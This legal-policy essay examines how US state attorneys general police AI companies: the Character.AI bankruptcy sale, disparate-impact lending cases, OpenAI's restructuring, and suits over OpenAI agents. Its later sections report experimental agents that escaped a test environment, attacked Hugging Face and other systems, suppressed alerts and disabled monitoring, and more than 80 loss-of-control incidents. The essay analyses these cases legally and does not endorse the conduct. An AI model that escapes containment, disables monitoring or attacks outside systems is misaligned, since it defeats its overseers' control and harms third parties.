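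By late November the coalition had grown to 42 members. They objected that the opening bidder, a company formed one day before Character.AI chose it, would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats included sexual exchanges and conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm.

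The states' best argument came from the privacy policy, which said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Under federal bankruptcy law, a company that has promised not to transfer personal data must either keep to its policy or go through a special review. In that review, an independent consumer privacy ombudsman advises the court, and the judge cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would violate other law, including state privacy law. A privacy statute can therefore affect the sale even when the state is unlikely to collect a penalty. The ombudsman in this case started on November 18.

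The states also asked Shannon to exclude the AI models trained on sensitive data from the sale. Jones (2026) supports this request in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, arguing that deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and that people can sometimes recover personal details from a model. The states cited FTC orders that made two companies, Everalbum and the owner of the diet app Kurbo, destroy algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Those orders are weak precedents for a contested case because both companies agreed to them. Excluding the models would also remove much of what a buyer is paying for, so creditors would lose money, including families with claims against Character.AI.

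The company announced the winning bids on December 2. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the opening bidder, won the app, brand and models for $24.7 million in cash plus other consideration, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. The cash from both deals equals about five months of the company's recent losses.

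In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company wrote that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is a substantial gain for the states, whether or not their objections caused it. The exclusion will not protect minors who registered as adults unless the company identifies them, and the sale still includes the trained models. The judge was due to consider the deals on December 7 and 8.

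Shannon may well approve the sale with conditions. In 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri faced similar objections to the sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with data on millions of people. Many states negotiated privacy terms with the buyer, and the court approved the sale over the objections of the rest.

### Discrimination without intent

Civil rights law applies when an AI system helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Even if the system works as advertised and nobody meant to discriminate, using it may be illegal because of its disparate impact on a protected group.

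Suppose a lender's model considers 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. It approves 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants, so the Black approval rate is 70% of the white rate. Federal employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The lender can still defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay. The state can then respond by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. If the lender could drop one input and approve 580 white and 520 Black applicants with no more defaults, the ratio would rise to about 90%, and the lender would have trouble justifying the original model.

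Massachusetts applied this reasoning to Earnest, a student loan company. The state's AG, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest's underwriting model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. The model did not use race directly, but Black and Hispanic students were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates. Campbell also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. In July 2025 Earnest settled for $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to test its models for unfair results, keep records of them and report to the AG. Campbell did not need an AI statute because she could rely on federal lending law and the state's UDAP statute.

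Other states have tried to make the rules more explicit. New Jersey's civil rights division, which is part of the AG's office, adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that explicitly cover automated decision tools. The rules apply to employers, landlords and lenders, among others. Colorado went further in 2024 with its AI Act, which would have required the developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature delayed the act, then replaced it before it took effect. The narrower replacement mainly requires telling people when automated systems affect important decisions about them, explaining bad outcomes and offering human review. Colorado's older civil rights laws still apply.

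State enforcement has mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. A state can still bring such a case under its own law, but it often needs data that companies do not have. Many lenders do not ask applicants about race, so investigators have to estimate it from names and addresses.

The law also fits lenders and employers better than the makers of general-purpose models. If a bank uses a chatbot to screen applicants, the bank makes the decision. In 2024, however, a federal judge in California allowed a private suit to proceed against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers using its tools. That theory might cover a company that builds a screening product, but applying it to a developer that only sold access to the underlying model would be a stretch.

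### OpenAI's charitable origins

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A charity has no shareholders, and humanity as a whole cannot sue over misuse of the charity's assets. The law makes the AG responsible for policing that misuse, and the AG can act before anyone is injured. Delaware's AG had authority over OpenAI because it was incorporated there, and California's because its headquarters and assets were there.

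In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, initially at up to a hundred times their investment. In December 2024 it proposed to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. According to the Florida Attorney General's complaint, half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI lifting the cap by early 2026. That deadline helps explain the AGs' leverage, because a lawsuit over charitable assets could have lasted well beyond it, even if OpenAI eventually won. In May 2025, after discussions with both AGs, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

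The AGs also used the review to raise consumer safety concerns. In September 2025, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board about reports of suicides linked to chatbots. According to *Too Much Chatter AGs Continue Criticism of AI Chatbots* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), they argued that a company must avoid harming people before it can claim to benefit humanity.

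On October 28, 2025, Jennings issued a statement that she did not object to the restructuring, subject to conditions, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The main safety and governance terms were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
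- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- OpenAI must give the AGs advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

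OpenAI also promised to stay in California. These terms would be hard to obtain under a consumer statute. A UDAP injunction can forbid a misleading safety claim, but it would rarely require directors to ignore profit.

Critics, including Public Citizen and a coalition of California nonprofits, thought the AGs had settled for too little. At the time of the deal, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were running the company and supervising it. The AGs partly addressed this by requiring the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year, but two directors could still be outvoted. Critics also objected to the financial terms. The Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth around $130 billion, but gave up its claim to all profits above the old cap. If OpenAI earns the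 enormous profits its founders once thought possible, the charity may have given up far more than it received.

*California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Drecksler, 2026) summarizes a POLITICO report that Bonta was examining OpenAI's part in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the agreement, he can ask whether the safety committee did the review OpenAI had promised, which an AG would not normally have the right to ask. But he has less leverage than in 2025, when he could threaten to hold up a transaction OpenAI badly wanted. Now he would have to prove that OpenAI broke the agreement and persuade a court to enforce it.

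This power does not extend to most of OpenAI's competitors. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI did not grow out of charities, so they have no such charitable assets for an AG to protect. Anthropic also has a public mission, but it has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Delaware law lets its shareholders sue to make the directors balance that mission against profit, but it gives the AG no comparable charitable trust claim.

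## Can these laws deal with frontier AI risks?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm its AI models had done to another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's experiments. The case is the clearest test so far of whether older laws can cover the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

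In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI runs such experiments without some of the safeguards it puts on public models, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI itself disclosed the breach on July 21, so the dispute is mostly about whether the company was at fault.

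Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control usually means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot stop it promptly. The count doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. The two counts probably use different definitions.

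Better records would settle some of these questions, but the state says it can't get them. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office and has published detailed technical and independent reports. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other.

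### Misleading assurances and unsafe tests

California's first claim is under its unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its internal policies. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

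A promise of constant monitoring is specific enough to prove true or false, so OpenAI will struggle to dismiss it as puffery. A better argument is that few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker runs experiments. OpenAI can also cite its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. But those warnings may weaken its defense against the rest of the claim, because they make the attack look foreseeable.

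The state can also call the testing itself unfair, an argument that would work even against a company that had made no promises about it. But testing for dangerous abilities has an obvious benefit, because a developer needs to know what a model can do before releasing it. California's case is therefore stronger if it focuses on weak containment and missed warnings than if it treats the experiments as wrong in themselves.

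OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Singling out one company may be unfair enforcement policy, but the complaint is a poor legal defense, because a careful company would plan for a danger the whole industry knows about.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. The penalties could be trivial. At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents would cost OpenAI at most $200,000 if the court counted each incident once. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

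### Public nuisance

The second claim is public nuisance. California must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right, and that the interference affects a considerable number of people. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI sold anything or misled anyone. Judges originally used the doctrine against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. AGs have since tried to apply it to products, with mixed results.

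Several states included nuisance claims in their suits against cigarette makers in the 1990s, but the 1998 settlement left the theory largely untested. Nuisance then became a leading theory in the opioid cases, in which drug makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion. Companies that didn't settle sometimes won. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because a manufacturer usually has no control over a product after selling it. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims based on the sale of products, which removed the basis for a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.

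Neither ruling binds California, whose courts have been friendlier to the theory. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld nuisance liability for three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They settled for $305 million. Bonta's claim also avoids the problem of control. It is more like a case against a factory that let a chemical escape than one against a drug company that sold pills, because the agents ran on OpenAI's models in OpenAI's research environment and no customer had misused them.

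The California Attorney General's harder task is to identify the public right at stake. A break-in at one company normally violates that company's rights, and Hugging Face can sue for itself. He argues that a future incident could affect anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. Barmann says the state's concerns include power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Courts can stop a nuisance before it does harm, but they usually want proof that the harm is likely.

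The state therefore needs to show a continuing danger. It alleges that OpenAI's agents have also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and that they gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July and built a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. If those changes work, there may be little continuing danger to abate.

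### Florida's request to stop development

Florida's attorney general's office had already made a nuisance claim in its June complaint. It asked the court to abate "a dangerous public nuisance", which it said OpenAI had created by releasing ChatGPT without proper safeguards. The claim faces the same objection that succeeded in Oklahoma, because it concerns a product already in customers' hands. But OpenAI still runs ChatGPT on its own servers, so it keeps much more control over its product than a drug company does.

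Besides limits on ChatGPT, Florida's September 28 motion seeks a temporary injunction against the development of new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved. The state cites the Hugging Face attack, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that the state calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and says only divine grace has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid.

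Florida also argues that OpenAI has asked for outside control. Stan quotes the motion as saying that the company asked to be tied "to the mast". The state points to an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which support enforced slowdowns if necessary. It also quotes Paul Christiano, who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" when he joined OpenAI's board in September. These statements are useful evidence that the danger is real, but they do not amount to consent, because a company can want rules for the whole industry and still oppose an order that stops only that company.

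A temporary injunction normally requires a strong case on the merits, a threat of irreparable harm and a benefit to the public. OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which makes Florida's request look less urgent. Florida can reply that OpenAI could end the voluntary pause at any time.

A 2001 decision by a Florida appeals court may be a bigger obstacle. Miami-Dade County had sued gun makers and asked for an order requiring safer designs. The court rejected the suit, partly because the county was trying to regulate guns through the courts instead of the legislature. OpenAI could make the same argument against an order that would require a county judge to decide who may approve guardrails and how good they must be. The order would also affect research that takes place largely outside Florida.

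The eight states' October suits also cover OpenAI's recent trouble with rogue agents, according to *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (Campbell, 2026) and *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Fortune, 2026). The agents' conduct could help these states show that OpenAI's general safety claims were false. Treating it as a computer crime is harder, because such offenses usually require someone to gain access knowingly or intentionally. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing.

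### Three kinds of harm

The table compares deception, product liability and nuisance in three situations.

| Theory | A released chatbot harms its user | An unreleased model harms a third party | A catastrophe has not yet happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Strong if the company made a specific false claim about the product | Possible if the company made false public claims about its testing | Possible for the same reason, even before any injury |
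| Product liability | Possible, but the company will dispute causation and whether a chatbot is a product | Poor fit, because nobody sold or supplied the model | Generally unavailable without an injury |
| Public nuisance | Doubtful, especially in states that reject nuisance claims over products | Better fit, because the company controlled the model, but the state must show harm or danger to the public | Possible if the state proves that serious harm is likely |

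Product liability is the hardest of these laws to apply to unreleased models. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies even ChatGPT is a product, and an experimental model on the company's own servers is much less likely to count as one. Negligence would fit better, since a company can be careless without selling anything, but the damages normally belong to the victim rather than the state. Attorneys general can use deception law earliest, but only when a company has said something false or left out something important.

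### Is existing law enough?

EPIC says no law exempts AI, and it has produced a guide with former federal enforcers on how current law covers chatbots used by children and teenagers. Bonta takes the same view of frontier models. When he announced the suit, he said nobody should build or test things that can hurt people, whether cars or toys, without proper safeguards.

Using existing laws has considerable advantages. California could investigate escaped agents without first passing a law about them, and the figure of more than 80 incidents became public because of that investigation. General laws can also cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, reached a similar conclusion about private lawsuits: developers already face substantial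 liability if they take too little care, including during a model's development and testing.

Bonta's comparison has a weakness. Cars and toys must meet detailed federal safety standards, which a court can consult when something goes wrong, but there is no comparable standard for how secure an AI test environment must be. A judge in San Francisco would have to work one out from the testimony of opposing experts, and a judge in Florida might choose a different one. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung describe tort law, the law of civil injuries, as a useful complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. Courts often lack technical expertise, and the harm from an AI disaster could exceed what a company could pay.

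Bankruptcy has already limited what Kentucky can collect from Character.AI. OpenAI is much richer, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. The threat of damages therefore gives a developer too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Suppose a careless experiment caused $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $100 million, and the court would add at least that much to the damages. The economics are sound, but courts usually reserve punitive damages for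 malicious or reckless conduct. Punitive damages are also unavailable under California's unfair competition law, so the proposal would help a private plaintiff like Hugging Face more than it would help Bonta.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI policy writer Dean Ball proposed that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would get protection from tort suits over customers' misuse of their models, and specialists would set the standards instead of judges and juries. But the protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which involved no customer, so Ball's plan leaves open who should deal with accidents inside a lab.

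Litigation is also slow compared with AI development, even when it moves quickly by legal standards, as it has here. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and Florida's request for urgent relief had been pending for more than two months by early December. Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since doing so can reduce their legal exposure. If California wins mainly on claims about OpenAI's assurances, other labs may respond by publishing vaguer ones.

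### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, address this last problem by making the largest developers publish their safety plans and follow them.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents |
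| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces it | The AG; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | The AG; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| Enforcement so far | No penalty publicly known | Not yet possible |

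SB 53 covers models used inside a lab as well as released ones. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the AG can seek a penalty without proving that anyone was deceived or hurt.

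SB 53's definitions are narrow, however. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack in July is not known to have hurt anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the attack met neither definition. This may help explain why the caption of California's complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. Bonta could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful business practice.

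The penalties are also small for companies of this size. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, though it defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI denied breaking the law.

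Neither statute sets a technical standard for test environments or lets an official stop a dangerous experiment. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to protect them before training began. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI may argue that Bonta is asking a judge for controls that the state declined to enact. The veto left nuisance law unchanged, but it could make a judge cautious about writing a detailed order.

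In September 2026, 26 AGs also asked Congress for a federal framework on AI. Their request is compatible with the AGs' earlier opposition to broad preemption if federal rules leave room for state enforcement. According to Barmann, OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive bill that is still before Congress. A federal agency could set one testing standard for every developer and demand evidence before an accident, which no AG can do for the whole country. Until an agency has that power, the limits on dangerous experiments will come mostly from the companies themselves and from whatever California's court orders.
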